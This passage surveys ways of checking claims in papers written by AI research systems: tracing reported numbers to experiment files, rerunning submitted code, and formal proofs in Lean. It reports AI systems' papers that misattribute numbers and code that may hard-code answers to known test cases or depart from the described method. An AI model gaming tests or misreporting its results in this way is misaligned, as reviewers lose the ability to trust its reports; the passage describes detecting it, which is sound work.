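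Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, of which 211 were reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no supporting record. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the proposed method was the baseline's. In another, a reported "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a timing line of 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

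Searching the files for the number would therefore miss most of the errors. Such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' own checker does not use a language model and adds two tests:

1. **Context.** It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to matching entries in the files. If *C* and *E* are these two sets of words, the score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|). With eight words in *C*, six in *E* and four in common, it is 4/√80 = 0.45. The score has to reach 0.12.
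2. **Decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. The real number has to score higher than all of them, which guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker accepted the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a context score of 0.11, so the checker did not accept it.

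The checker accepted 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. But it missed many traceable numbers. In a held-out sample, 19 of the 31 results it did not accept were traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would usually have been wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted seven of the untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the checker to confirm what it can and the language model to sort the rest for human review.

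### Running the code and checking the proof

An experiment's log may be wrong. Rather than rely on logs, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reran the submitted code and compared the new score with the one in the paper, allowing for random variation. They audited 75 papers from five AI research systems. All 12 papers tested from their own system, ScientistOne, passed this test, compared with only 42% of papers from the worst system.

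Reproducing a score shows that the code produces it, but not that the code solves the problem. A program that contains the answers to known test cases would get the same score every time. Meng and colleagues therefore had language models inspect each paper's code for such tricks and compare it with the method the paper described. The code matched the description in 20–80% of the other systems' papers and in 14 of ScientistOne's 15.

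For a new mathematical result, a formal proof can take the place of a source. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers, although this is false of ordinary subtraction. The proof is correct, but a paper that stated the result in plain words could mislead its readers.

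### Which missing sources each method can replace

| Method | What it can replace | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples, semantic entropy | A source on a fact that the model has probably learned but the checker cannot find | Accepts errors that the model repeats |
| Self-questioning | The same | The model may repeat the error when it answers the questions |
| Probes | The same, if labelled examples of similar questions exist | Less accurate on new kinds of questions |
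| Conformal filtering | None; it sets the cutoff for another method's score | Requires labelled cases like the new ones |
| Experiment logs | A publication confirming a new experimental result | Cannot show that the experiment was sound |
| Running the code again | A publication confirming a new computational result | Repeats any flaw in the code |
| Formal proof | A publication confirming a new theorem | The formal statement may differ from the claim in the text |

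For private facts and events after the model's training, methods that question the model can suggest that a claim is doubtful but can't confirm it. If ten samples give ten different attendance figures for a board meeting, the model is probably guessing. If they all give the same figure, the model may still be guessing a number that is typical for a board.

No method in the table can confirm that nobody has tested something, because confirming that requires a thorough search of full papers. None can settle a disagreement between experts either, though a checker can report the competing views and the reasons for them.
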